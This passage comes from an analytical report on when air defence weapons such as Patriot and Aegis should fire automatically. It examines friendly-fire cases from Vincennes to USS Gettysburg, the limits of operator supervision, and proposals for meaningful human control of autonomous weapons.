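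Suppose each of the two checks wrongly passes 100 of every 1,000 friendly aircraft as enemy missiles. If the checks make their mistakes independently, the second catches 90 of the 100 aircraft that the first gets wrong, so the battery fires at 10. But if 80 of each check's 100 mistakes come from faults in the radar track, which both checks use, both will get the same 80 aircraft wrong. Each makes its other 20 mistakes independently among the remaining 920 aircraft, so both get an average of 920 × (20 ÷ 920)², or about 0.4, of those wrong. The battery therefore fires at about 80 friendly aircraft, eight times as many as with independent checks.

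| Mistakes due to a shared fault, out of each check's 100 | Friendly aircraft fired on, two checks | Friendly aircraft fired on, three checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 27 | 21 |
| 50 | 53 | 50 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 |

In the bottom row, adding a third check, or even a tenth, makes almost no difference. Getting well below 80 requires repairing the track or adding a check that does not use it.

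Sources of identification can be less independent than they seem. An IFF reply comes from the aircraft's own equipment rather than the radar, but a crew can attach it to the wrong radar track. On Vincennes, the crew attached what may have been another aircraft's reply to the airliner's track, and anyone who then checked the track for its identity found the same error.

Even a pilot's visual identification may not be an independent check. Trsek describes how two US F-15 fighters shot down two US Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters' transponders had the wrong settings, and their replies were intermittent. The crew of a radar aircraft knew that the helicopters were in the area but did not tell the fighter pilots. When the pilots looked at the helicopters, they mistook them for Hinds, a Soviet-made type that Iraq used. Because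 the pilots had no reason to expect friendly helicopters, they may have been more likely to see enemy ones.

Questions 3 and 6 can share a fault if the operator sees only the symbol the software has assigned. A yes to question 6 then means someone can stop the weapon, but not that they will know when to. Before counting the operator as a second check, a commander should find out what the operator can see that the software has not already used.

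### When to ask again

The answers go out of date. New software or a new mission can change the answer to question 1, and new rules of engagement can change the answers to 2 and 7. If a nearby airport reopens, that affects question 3, and a shift change may put an untrained operator at the console. CNA's dimension of duration and geographic extent covers the slower version of this problem, in which a mission outlasts the conditions its planners assumed.

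A commander can deal with slow changes by giving each order for automatic mode an expiry time. If nobody renews a four-hour order, the battery's crew goes back to approving each shot. The crew needs a warning, perhaps half an hour beforehand, so that the change does not surprise them in the middle of an attack. For faster changes, the commander needs a list of events that require going through the flowchart again at once, such as an IFF failure or the loss of contact with headquarters. Work notes that Patriot and Aegis can return quickly to human control, and considers this especially important when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace.

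Under Work's seventh principle, evidence that the weapon is misbehaving must also lead to action. After a mistaken engagement, the commander should go back at least as far as question 3. Putting Patriot's launchers on standby in 2003 added a human step before launch but did not make the software better at telling aircraft from missiles.

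## Patriot and Aegis put through the same questions

In the late 1960s the Department of Defense studied whether the Army and the Navy could share an air defence missile system, and concluded that a fully common system was impractical. Montgomery argues that developing separate systems led to very different training and doctrine for the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, although the two weapons remain "extraordinarily similar". Commanders therefore answer the seven employment questions differently for each, and only some of the differences come from the equipment.

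### Two comparisons and their evidence

Scharre (2018) argues in *Army of None* that the main difference is who writes the rules. An Aegis crew writes its own firing statements and the captain approves them, so the automation carries out the captain's intentions. On Patriot in 2003, designers and testers had written the rules years earlier, and the soldiers at the consoles had to trust them.

Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis school in Dahlgren, Virginia, watched a crew fire simulated missiles, and interviewed the school's commander, Captain Pete Galluch. Galluch had 18 years of experience and had served on three Aegis ships before commanding one. The officer who decided in the Tornado case was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training.

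Scharre slightly overstates the difference in software, because Patriot crews could already enter corridors and zones in the 1980s. The difference in attitude is better supported. Galluch's crew treated automatic fire as something to switch on briefly and watch closely, while the Army had taught Patriot crews to trust it.

Scharre also relies on the Navy's record. By 2018, Aegis ships had gone almost 30 years without another accident like Flight 655. But Galluch was happy to sail for months with no firing statements active. A navy that seldom uses automatic fire has few chances to make mistakes with it, so the record is stronger evidence of the Navy's caution than of the automatic mode's safety.

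Montgomery worries about the opposite error, in which a ship waits for permission and responds too late. Montgomery's evidence on Aegis comes largely from interviews with operators, including a former air defence instructor at the Navy's surface warfare school. The evidence on Patriot comes from published accounts of 2003.

According to Montgomery, the Army accepted supervised automatic fire because Patriot had a specific mission, a small area to defend and a known, limited type of threat. The Navy insisted on the captain's approval because Aegis can engage many kinds of target in every direction, and a mistaken launch at sea could have serious political consequences. Montgomery thinks relying on that approval demands "near-omniscience".

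In Montgomery's flowchart for autonomous employment, one block, labelled A, separates the two systems. Patriot commanders "invariably" answer yes to it, and Aegis commanders "almost always" answer no. This describes the services' habits in 2003 and 2019 fairly well, but "invariably" is too strong. After the F/A-18 was shot down, Patriot batteries needed outside approval for every shot, although the weapon and the enemy were the same as the day before.

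Scharre and Montgomery both think the crew of Vincennes would have done better to rely more on Aegis. They differ mainly in that Scharre is more concerned about shots at the wrong object, and Montgomery about missiles that arrive while someone is still deciding.

### The seven answers

The Patriot answers below describe a battery in the 2003 war. The Aegis answers describe a warship on the open sea in wartime, with few friendly aircraft nearby.

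| Question | Patriot in 2003 | Aegis in the open sea | Main source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approved for this use? | Yes | Yes | None |
| 2. Permitted class of target? | Ballistic missiles, plus anti-radiation missiles in self-defence | Aircraft, missiles and ships, as the rules of engagement allow | Hardware and organisation |
| 3. Able to tell the target from other traffic? | Not reliably | Usually | Surroundings |
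| 4. Too little time to approve each shot? | Yes for missiles | Yes for a salvo or a very fast missile | Surroundings |
| 5. Limits on area and duration? | Zones on the map, but automatic mode could stay on for days | Limits in each statement, which the captain activates for a fight | Software and organisation |
| 6. Can a trained operator see and stop it? | Could stop it, but had learned to trust it | Can stop it, and practises doing so | Training |
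| 7. Ordered by an authorised commander? | Yes, but a lieutenant might decide on the shot | Yes, by the captain or a deputy with written authority | Organisation |

Aegis has the broader list of targets because its hardware links one radar to weapons against aircraft, ships and submarines. Patriot's list was short in 2003 because of its orders. Patriot's software mistakenly put the Tornado in a permitted class, so the short list did not protect it, even though a short list should make a weapon safer.

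The difference in identification would largely disappear if the two weapons swapped locations. The answer to question 3 could be yes for a Patriot battery on a remote island with no friendly aircraft, and might be no for an Aegis ship beside a busy airport. Even in mid-ocean, a ship escorting an aircraft carrier has friendly jets flying towards it at all hours, just as an attacker would.

Some of Patriot's trouble came from its software rather than its surroundings. Scharre reports that the system's tendency to classify aircraft as anti-radiation missiles had already come up in testing before the war. The failure to correct this fault or warn the crews was organisational.

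The flexibility of Aegis also makes it harder to understand. Montgomery cites a 1987 warning by Michael Lindemann of the Naval Surface Weapons Center that a ship might have as many as 75 doctrine statements, with no simple way for a commander to understand their combined effect. Seventy-five statements form 2,775 pairs that could interact, and larger combinations could interact too. Patriot's few modes are easier to remember, but the tactical director in 2003 still lost track of one.

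Galluch handles this complexity through preparation. A board of officers and senior enlisted sailors starts writing the statements months before a deployment and groups them so that the captain can activate a whole set with one button. When the ship reaches a new region, the crew first runs the statements with the firing key off to see whether anything in the normal traffic would set off a launch. This test could expose a rule that fires at airliners, but as Scharre points out, it cannot show what the rules will do in wartime traffic.

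At Dahlgren, the crew let Aegis fire automatically, then pressed a button that destroyed the simulated missile in flight. Patriot's operators could stop a missile too, since the Army board thought the tactical director should have done so in 2003. Hardware therefore does not explain the difference in question 6. Before stopping a missile, someone has to suspect a mistake, and crews learn to do that from practice.

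Hawley told Scharre that Aegis crews get regular feedback because they use the system every day around the world. Patriot crews on deployment mostly watch screens that show little activity. The Army also judges Patriot commanders by how many trained crews they have ready, which gives the commanders a reason not to make the tests harder.

In principle, the Army could adopt much of the Navy's practice without buying a different weapon, by giving the decision to more senior officers, training them for longer and switching automatic fire on for shorter periods. Hawley doubted that it would, calling the Army "too sloppy an organization" for the rigour this requires.

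Having a senior officer make the decision does not by itself solve the problem. A ship's captain decided to fire at Flight 655, and another captain made the mistake described below aboard USS Gettysburg.

### Four settings and the block that decides each

The answers for the same weapon can also differ between settings. In this table, the "deciding block" is the one that most clearly separates the setting from a similar case with a different outcome.

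| Setting | Deciding block | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot against ballistic missiles only | 3: yes, because of their speed and path | Automatic fire under supervision |
| Patriot against aircraft, with friendly flights nearby | 3: no | Approval of each shot |
| Aegis in the open ocean at war, facing a salvo | 4: yes | Automatic fire under supervision |
| Aegis near civil air routes in peacetime | 7: no, because nobody has ordered automatic mode | Approval of each shot |

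**Patriot against ballistic missiles.** Ballistic missiles can be identified by their speed and path, and they leave too little time to approve each shot, so the answers to questions 3 and 4 are usually yes. The crew can also limit automatic fire to the direction missiles may come from. If the remaining answers are yes, the commander can order automatic fire.

That conclusion assumes that the missile on the screen exists. *Analysis and Design of a Cooperative Weapon Assignment Module* (Brown, 2006) makes a similar assumption in its design for software that would match weapons such as Patriot and Aegis to incoming missiles. It assumes the defence knows how many threats there are and what each one is aimed at. The software can then work out which interceptor to use, but that calculation is worthless if the radar has detected a missile that isn't there.

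Robert Riggs, a reporter who accompanied a Patriot unit in 2003, described false ballistic missile tracks that sometimes matched no real object and sometimes matched friendly aircraft. If such tracks are common, the answer to question 3 becomes no even when the enemy uses only missiles.

For Patriot against aircraft, the chart stops at question 3, before the commander considers time. The answer could change even with the same software. If commanders kept friendly and civilian aircraft out of a zone, and everyone obeyed, the battery would have less to tell apart and might fire automatically inside it.

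Poor identification may also lead friendly pilots to attack a battery they fear. Montgomery describes how a US F-16 destroyed a Patriot battery's radar in 2003 after the battery had locked on to the aircraft. Nobody was hurt, and another pilot later expressed relief that there was one fewer radar to target them.

When Aegis is at war in the open ocean, with no friendly aircraft nearby, identification is easier and the outcome depends on reaction time. In the Dahlgren simulator, Scharre saw a manual shot take well under a minute. Semi-automatic control cut that time by more than half, and in Auto-Special the missile launched within a few seconds of the key being turned.

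Suppose those times are 45, 20 and 5 seconds, and the ship first detects a sea-skimming missile 25 kilometres away. The table shows the missile's distance from the ship when the first interceptor launches.

| Control setting | Missile at 300 metres a second | Missile at 1,000 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, 45 seconds | 11.5 km | Has already hit |
| Semi-automatic, 20 seconds | 19 km | 5 km |
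| Auto-Special, 5 seconds | 23.5 km | 20 km |

Waiting for approval lets a single slower missile get somewhat closer but still leaves a chance to intercept it. Only Auto-Special leaves much room for a second attempt against the faster missile. Galluch thinks manual control works for one or two threats, but a watch crew of ten or twelve can miss some if missiles come from several directions while the crew is also controlling fighters and fighting off patrol boats.

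These times exclude any delay before someone turns the firing key. In the demonstration of Auto-Special, the key was off until Galluch ordered it on, and the tactical action officer turned it off as soon as the missile launched. When a crew uses the key this way, even Auto-Special needs a human action before each shot. A crew facing a salvo has to leave the key on to get the full benefit of automatic fire.

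Crews at sea sometimes have more time. Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* describes a drone that dropped several thousand feet and accelerated towards the ship. The crew manoeuvred evasively to find out its purpose, assumed it was hostile and then shot it down. The answer to question 4 was no for this drone, and the crew used the time to gain information that the radar track alone did not provide.

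When Aegis operates near civil air routes in peacetime, the chart may stop at question 3 for aircraft, because an airliner and a military aircraft can look alike on radar. For sea-skimming missiles, the answer to that question can still be yes because they fly so low. A captain could then pass questions 4 to 6 but leave the chart at question 7, because peacetime orders favour restraint.

Montgomery illustrates the possible consequences with an invented scenario. To assert freedom of navigation, the destroyer USS Nitze passes within 12 nautical miles of Fiery Cross Reef, where China has installed anti-ship missiles. It is dusk, when both the crew's eyes and the ship's infrared sensors work less well. The firing key is off, and Aegis is set to wait for an operator's permission.

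The tactical action officer reports incoming missiles, and the crew sounds the alarm seconds later. The ship then has less than five seconds left, which puts the missiles about 5 kilometres away, as in the semi-automatic row of the table. Interceptors leave the ship, so somebody must have turned the key, but the approval comes too late to save the ship. The interceptors are still climbing when YJ-12 missiles strike the hull at three times the speed of sound.

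A "yes" at question 7 might have saved Nitze. Before the passage, the captain could have activated a statement restricted to very low, very fast objects coming from the direction of the reef, and left the key on. This would have excluded airliners overhead, but the ship could still have fired at a false radar echo, which is more likely near a coast.

The story makes automatic fire look better than it would on an average passage, because the attack is certain. Suppose automatic fire would save 150 lives in an attack, and a mistaken launch would kill 150 people. Automatic fire then saves lives on balance only if an attack is more likely than a mistaken launch. In peacetime both chances are very small, and nobody knows either well. A mistaken launch could also start a war, which favours restraint, though losing a destroyer could start one too.

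Montgomery recognises that in a tense area between peace and war, short warning times favour trusting the machine, while the risk of escalation favours leaving the decision to a person. The officers Montgomery interviewed would allow automatic fire only if the ship and crew were in mortal danger, but aboard Nitze the first sign of such danger was the missiles themselves. The captain therefore needs to decide beforehand what would trigger the change to automatic fire, such as intelligence that launchers ashore are preparing to fire, and practise the change with the crew.

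### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The case for Aegis as the safer model weakened in the early hours of 22 December 2024. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, responsible for the air defence of a US carrier group in the Red Sea, mistook two F/A-18s returning to the carrier for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, and launched a missile at each jet.

The two aviators in the first jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second missile burned out and passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target, and nobody died. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that investigators found Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet but had not fired at it. The cruiser had the latest version of Aegis, according to American Homefront Project (2025).

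Both the equipment and the crew failed on Gettysburg, unlike on Vincennes. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists repeated faults in the ship's IFF and in Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The crew had also reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar aircraft overhead had problems with its radar too.

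The sailors on watch did not know the IFF was failing. They believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and somebody had tagged the two jets "unknown". The captain had been surprised to learn that the carrier group had reassigned some strike jets to air defence that night, and had called his superiors to express concern. The air defence plan had not reached every unit that needed it.

An honest answer to question 3 would have been "no" or "unknown", and either would have led to "approval of each shot" on the chart. But investigators treated the shots as the captain's own decision, so a person was already approving them. As on Vincennes, the captain had only the crew's bad information.

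Automatic fire might not have done worse. The invented Aegis statement for sea-skimming missiles requires a speed above 500 knots. A jet slowing to land on a carrier flies well below that, so the statement would not have fired if the radar had measured the jet's speed correctly. A broader rule against any unidentified aircraft approaching the carrier could have fired at both jets, because the faulty IFF meant there was no reply to protect them.

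The case is also a test of the strengths that Scharre found at Dahlgren.

| Strength of the Aegis approach | What happened with Gettysburg |
|---|---|
| Crews gain experience in the place where they operate | The ship had returned to the Red Sea three days earlier, and had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier group |
| Crews do not trust the system blindly | The crew wrongly believed that IFF and Link 16 were working |
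| An experienced captain decides | The captain had a poor picture of the situation, and the crew could not correct it |
| Crews can stop an engagement after launch | The battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes |

The last row is the most worrying, because someone had already called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." A stop button is of little use if such a warning does not reach whoever can press it, and The War Zone reports that people on the ship ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

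Investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him. The Navy had removed him from command in January 2025. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, admitted that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the carrier group from worn equipment and limited practice.

The short official account, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to too little joint training, weak cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people did not speak up firmly enough. It does not mention the faulty equipment. Yet a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and another put spending on Aegis fixes since the incident at more than $55 million. A better-trained crew on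 another ship could have met the same fault.

The comparison also has to account for the scale of the fighting. By the time of the incident, the Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times in little over a year. Two friendly jets were fired on, which is at most one mistaken engagement per 100 attacks. In 2003, Patriot had two mistaken engagements for nine enemy missiles, or about 22 per 100.

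The gap is large, but the two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because some attempted attacks on the Navy do not require an Aegis ship to shoot anything down. The figures also leave out how many friendly aircraft flew within range, which matters at least as much as the number of enemy missiles. The figures make it plausible that the Navy's approach is safer, but they do not show by how much.

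Scharre claimed high reliability for Aegis only "at least during peacetime", and doubted it would hold up against the surprises of combat. The Gettysburg case supports that doubt. The Navy can give its crews much more practice and responsibility than the Army gave Patriot crews, but this advantage shrinks when ships deploy separately and crews get used to faulty equipment.

### Possible misidentifications in 2025 and 2026

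There seems to be no documented case of Patriot or Aegis misidentifying and firing at a friendly aircraft in 2025 or 2026. Several incidents in the war with Iran, which began in February 2026, could be mistaken for one.

On 2 March three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six aviators survived. US Central Command blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests ground-launched missiles. A day later, people familiar with the case said ground fire was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*.

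A US aircraft also downed a US F-16 on 4 December. Phillips (2026), in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*, reports that the military attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting". Abraham's (2026) list of friendly fire in the war, in *Iran war*, includes these four fighters and no loss to Patriot or Aegis. This is only weak evidence that neither system made a mistake, because such lists count lost aircraft but not near misses, and the Navy took almost a year to publish its findings on Gettysburg.

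An explosion in Bahrain on 9 March is harder to classify. It injured dozens of civilians and damaged homes. The US military called it a direct Iranian drone attack, but Bahrain's government later said a Patriot had been involved in intercepting a drone over the area, as Landay, Pell and El Dahan (2026) reported for Reuters.

*Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* (Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, 2026) concludes with moderate to high confidence that a US-operated Patriot interceptor passed over the neighbourhood at the time of the explosion. It also notes the absence of debris from an Iranian drone. These findings do not establish a misidentification. The battery may have fired at a real drone or a false track, or the interceptor may have malfunctioned.

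The commander's chart has no question about what lies beneath the interceptor's path. A battery can identify a drone correctly, fire within every limit and still injure people below. The best place to deal with this is question 5, which could exclude directions in which an interceptor would explode above homes. Firing at a drone coming from one of those directions would then need a person's approval, and the crew would have to weigh the harm from shooting it down against the harm from letting it through.

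## Whether supervision does what the charts assume

Directive 3000.09 exempts some weapons from senior review partly because an operator supervises them. The commander's chart likewise allows automatic fire only if a trained operator can see what the weapon is doing and stop it. Supervision is a yes-or-no question in both charts. But it protects an airliner only if the operator stops the weapon in time, and having a trained operator present doesn't ensure that.

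### What an operator needs to stop a shot

| Requirement | Question to ask | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Does the operator have evidence that the software has not already used? | The battery that shot down the Tornado lacked both the IFF codes and the wider air picture |
| Understanding | Does the operator know the weapon's current mode and its usual mistakes? | The tactical director in the F/A-18 case did not realise that "ready" would mean "fire" |
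| Time | Can the operator notice, think and act before the damage is done? | A missile first appears five seconds from the ship |
| Authority | May the person who notices a mistake stop the weapon without asking? | An officer on Vincennes suggested that the track might be an airliner, but only the captain could act on it |
| Means | Does the control work, and does the operator know where it is? | The crew of USS John S. McCain lost track of which station was steering |

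A weakness in meeting one requirement can make the others useless. If each of the five held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, all five would hold at the same time only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵).

The McCain case shows how a crew can lose control of a system that still works, although it did not involve a weapon. In August 2017 the destroyer collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes how steering passed from one station to another by accident, and the confused crew could not regain control in time. The Navy first blamed the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made such errors more likely.

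Even a good supervisor may be too late to prevent the first mistake. Suppose an automatic gun fires at a new target every four seconds, and its operator needs ten seconds to see that it is attacking friendly drones and switch it off. By then it will have fired at three. That may be tolerable for drones, but if the first target is an airliner, even stopping the gun before its second shot may not save the passengers.

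### Twenty-eight air defence systems

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. Of these, 11 are close-in weapons, 11 defend a wider area, and six defend against ballistic missiles. For each system, they recorded what the software can do alone and how upgrades have changed this. Where they could find the figures, they recorded how fast the system responds and how many targets it can handle. They also studied five shootdowns in detail: Flight 655, the two Patriot cases of 2003, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran in 2020.

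They conclude that automation has left operators with a role that is "minimal" but also "impossibly complex". The software performs most of the tasks, but the operator has to catch its occasional mistakes, which requires knowing how it reaches its answers. Operators may have too little to do for hours and then far more than they can handle within seconds.

Several close-in weapons reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. The Russian S-400, which covers a larger area, takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. An operator can press a button within six seconds but will rarely have enough time to find a reason to press it.

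Bode and Watts acknowledge that the catalogue has limits. It draws on open sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and cannot show what the rules of engagement allow. A weapon that can fire automatically may rarely do so. The five shootdowns are also all failures, so they show how human control breaks down but not how often.

On Vincennes and in the Tornado case, people ordered the shot, so the weapon was not firing automatically under supervision. This makes the finding a bigger problem for the charts, because people who can approve a mistaken shot can also fail to veto one, and in automatic mode the weapon fires if they do nothing.

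Bode and Watts also fear that states will come to accept this reduced role as normal without debating it. They cite a 1987 US law that requires an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences use lethal force. Nobody has defined the phrase, and Hawley thinks it requires little more than a "warm body" at the console.

They argue that for control to be meaningful, operators must understand how the weapon selects targets and what is happening around them, and must be able to question the software's output and abort. Some of this depends on equipment. The manufacturer of Crotale, a French close-in system, says that its infrared camera lets an operator tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, which radar cannot do. With a camera like this, the operator can check the track against an image.

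### Experiments on people who monitor machines

Laboratory studies also suggest that people are poor at catching the mistakes of a machine that usually works. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine. The volunteers also had to catch the engine faults that the system missed. They caught 82 per cent of these faults when the system's reliability varied, but only 33 per cent when it stayed constant. They monitored the engine well when that was their only task.

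Both results matter for air defence. A battery's crew has little reason to keep checking software that has been right for weeks, and crews in combat usually have other work. Captain Rogers, for example, was fighting gunboats when he needed to look at an altitude display.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared students who flew a simulator using only gauges with students who also had a computer that warned them of events. The computer sometimes missed events that the gauges showed clearly. Students with only the gauges responded to 97 per cent of these events, while students with the computer responded to 59 per cent, apparently because they had come to rely on its warnings and stopped looking at the gauges.

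These experiments are old and used volunteers with little at stake, and trained crews may do better. But the differences are large, and real operators face pressures that the volunteers did not. A commander should not assume that an operator will catch nearly every mistake visible on the screen.

### The case for a five-second minimum

ARI wants Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Time-critical defences would be exempt.

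The best argument for the proposal concerns newer weapons. Patriot and Aegis follow rules that people wrote, so engineers can usually work out afterwards why they failed. Software that learns from examples can make mistakes with high confidence in unfamiliar surroundings and give no warning. ARI's example is Maven, a Pentagon system that finds objects in images. Its developers trained it on images from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it was little use in Ukraine until they added images from there. Somebody has to notice such failures, and training doesn't help operators do that if they have no time to think.

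A legal minimum would also make approval by a person the default, and anyone who wanted a weapon to fire faster would have to explain why. An inspector can check a five-second delay in the software far more easily than "appropriate levels of human judgment".

There is less evidence for the number itself. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* acknowledges that there is little direct research and relies largely on a study of drivers, *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017). Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated traffic clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the cars on a plan and estimate their relative speeds.

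ARI infers that people understand very little in under three seconds and gain little after seven. That roughly fits the finding that estimates of the cars' positions stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds, but estimates of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. An air defence operator needs to know an object's speed and whether it is climbing or descending, so five seconds is probably too short for a sound judgement. ARI presents it only as a minimum and says that operators also need training and clear displays.

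ARI argues that waiting can also do harm, citing a study in which ten-second delays in position updates made it harder to tell friend from foe. But those delays left operators with old data, which can mislead them, whereas a pause while fresh data arrives gives them more information.

The proposal also leaves unclear what happens if the operator does nothing for five seconds. If the weapon then fires, the rule resembles Patriot's operator override time with a minimum setting of five seconds. If the weapon waits for approval, the rule is much stricter, and the approval requirement matters more than the five seconds.

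### Five seconds against incoming missiles

In the Aegis example, the ship first detects the sea-skimming missiles 25 kilometres away. Suppose Aegis needs five seconds to launch an interceptor and the law adds a five-second review. The table shows how far away a missile is when the interceptor launches.

| Review | Missile at 300 metres a second | Missile at 1,000 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 km | 20 km |
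| Five seconds for the whole attack | 22 km | 15 km |
| Five seconds for each missile in turn: the fourth of four | 17.5 km | 0 km: it hits at that moment |

A single review uses some of the ship's margin but still leaves time to fire. If one operator reviews each target separately, the fourth review ends after 20 seconds, when a fast missile is still 5 kilometres away. Aegis then needs five more seconds to launch, and by that time the missile has reached the ship. A law would therefore have to say whether the five seconds of review apply to each target or to the whole attack.

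Close-in weapons have less time to respond. If a missile flying at 1,000 metres a second first appears 10 kilometres away, a weapon with a six-second response engages it at 4 kilometres. If the response takes five seconds longer, the missile hits before the weapon can fire. Against rockets fired at a tank from close range, the defence may have only milliseconds.

A crew may have more time against a lone ballistic missile. Bode and Watts give Patriot's reported radar range as 150 kilometres and its range against ballistic missiles as 20 kilometres. A missile flying at 1,500 metres a second would cover the 130 kilometres in between in 87 seconds. The radar may not detect a small warhead until it is much closer than 150 kilometres, but even half of the 87 seconds would leave enough time for a five-second pause.

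ARI avoids most of these problems by exempting defences against incoming munitions. But the exemption depends on correct identification, which failed in the known cases.

| Case | What the crew or software took the aircraft for | Likely effect of a five-second minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Flight 655, 1988 | Fighter | None, because the captain had more than three minutes |
| Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | None, because the defence would be exempt and the crew already had about a minute |
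| F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile | None, because the defence would be exempt |
| Two F/A-18s, 2024 | Anti-ship missiles | None, because the defence would be exempt |

ARI puts the time in the Tornado case at less than ten seconds and uses it to show how little time operators get. The British inquiry's figure of about one minute is more reliable, because the inquiry investigated that engagement. By that figure, the crew had time to think, and the problem was that they had nothing to check the symbol against.

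The minimum could still help with weapons that attack vehicles or people on the ground, where a few seconds rarely matter to the defender. It would do little to make Patriot or Aegis safer unless the exemption required evidence other than the weapon's own track that the target was a missile.

### Does control require the ability to intervene?

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the ability to intervene is the wrong test. He compares four definitions of "meaningful human control", a phrase campaigners have used since 2013 for what they want international law to require. Three, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the campaign group Article 36 and the Red Cross, require some ability to intervene. The fourth, from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, instead requires informed decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and proper design,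 testing and training.

DiNapoli proposes a simpler definition, under which control is generally meaningful if a person can "understand and shape" what the system does. People can do this by designing and testing the weapon, operating it, or overseeing it, and if they have less control in one of these ways, they need more in another. DiNapoli compares this to a father who lets his own child walk ahead because he has taught her to stop at the road, but may hold the hand of a neighbour's child. On this view, a well-tested weapon may remain under human control even during an engagement too fast for anyone to interrupt.

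DiNapoli's standard describes existing missile defences better than a rule requiring a veto that operators have no time to use. It isn't necessarily lenient. Patriot's operators could stop a shot in 2003, but by this standard the Army's control was already weak, because the Army had neither fixed the software's known identification fault nor warned the crews about it.

It is hard to decide when the standard is met. DiNapoli regards its vagueness as a strength and compares it to the "reasonable person" in negligence law. But courts clarify what that phrase means by deciding cases in public, whereas weapon reviews are mostly secret. DiNapoli also cites the view that state practice can clarify a vague rule. That worries Bode and Watts, who think state practice has been lowering the standard for decades.

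Larry Lewis reaches a similar position from battlefield evidence in a study for CNA (2018). Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, although people made the targeting decisions. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. From 2009 the international force put more effort into planning, for example by studying normal civilian activity in an area before an operation. Lewis found that such measures reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the missions.

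Lewis therefore wants human control throughout the targeting process, and wants governments to judge weapons by how often they hit the wrong target. The Afghan figures show that human judgement often fails, but they leave out the times when a soldier noticed a mistake and held fire. CNA lists air defence among the settings where civilians are rare or easy to identify, but Flight 655 and the two later airliners show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

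Lewis's approach suits Patriot well. Loading the IFF codes and connecting the battery to the wider air picture would have protected the Tornado better than a longer pause before firing. But plans can change at the last minute, as they did on the night Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets, so someone must still be able to recognise friendly aircraft and stop the shots.

Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, makes the strongest case against new restrictions. He argues that well-designed software can identify targets more reliably than people, because hunger, fatigue, fear and time pressure do not affect it. Better identification and aim would allow smaller warheads, or even bombs without explosives. He ordered the use of such bombs over northern Iraq to destroy air defence weapons placed near protected sites. He also expects Russia and China to ignore restrictions, leaving the countries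 that obey them at a disadvantage.

An operator's veto can stop correct shots as well as wrong ones, which its supporters can overlook. Suppose a battery would rightly fire at 100 missiles and wrongly at four friendly aircraft. An operator who stops half of the wrong shots and 3 per cent of the right ones saves two aircraft but lets three missiles through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the missiles would hit.

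The Vincennes case supports Deptula's claim, since Aegis correctly recorded the airliner climbing while a crew under stress reported a descent. Patriot is evidence against it, because the system reported missiles that were not there. Deptula gives no error rates, and his claim applies only to properly designed software. Lewis's proposal to compare the mistakes of autonomous and other weapons would be a fair test if it covered the same targets, traffic and urgency.

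DiNapoli objects with the case of an autonomous drone that lawfully attacks a group of fighters and kills several civilians. A person might have waited one more block, which would have spared the civilians. Error rates would not settle this objection. It is a good reason to want human judgement when there is time to use it, but it has less force when a missile is seconds from a ship.

### The decision in Geneva

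On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drawing up international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. DiNapoli writes that the United States has repeatedly rejected international proposals for meaningful human control, but thinks US practice already comes close to that standard.

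The drafters will have to decide whether to require an ability to intervene and, if so, what it involves. If the only requirement is that an operator can stop the weapon, the Patriot batteries of 2003 would meet it.

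## Proposals of 2025 and 2026: permission tied to mission, place and time

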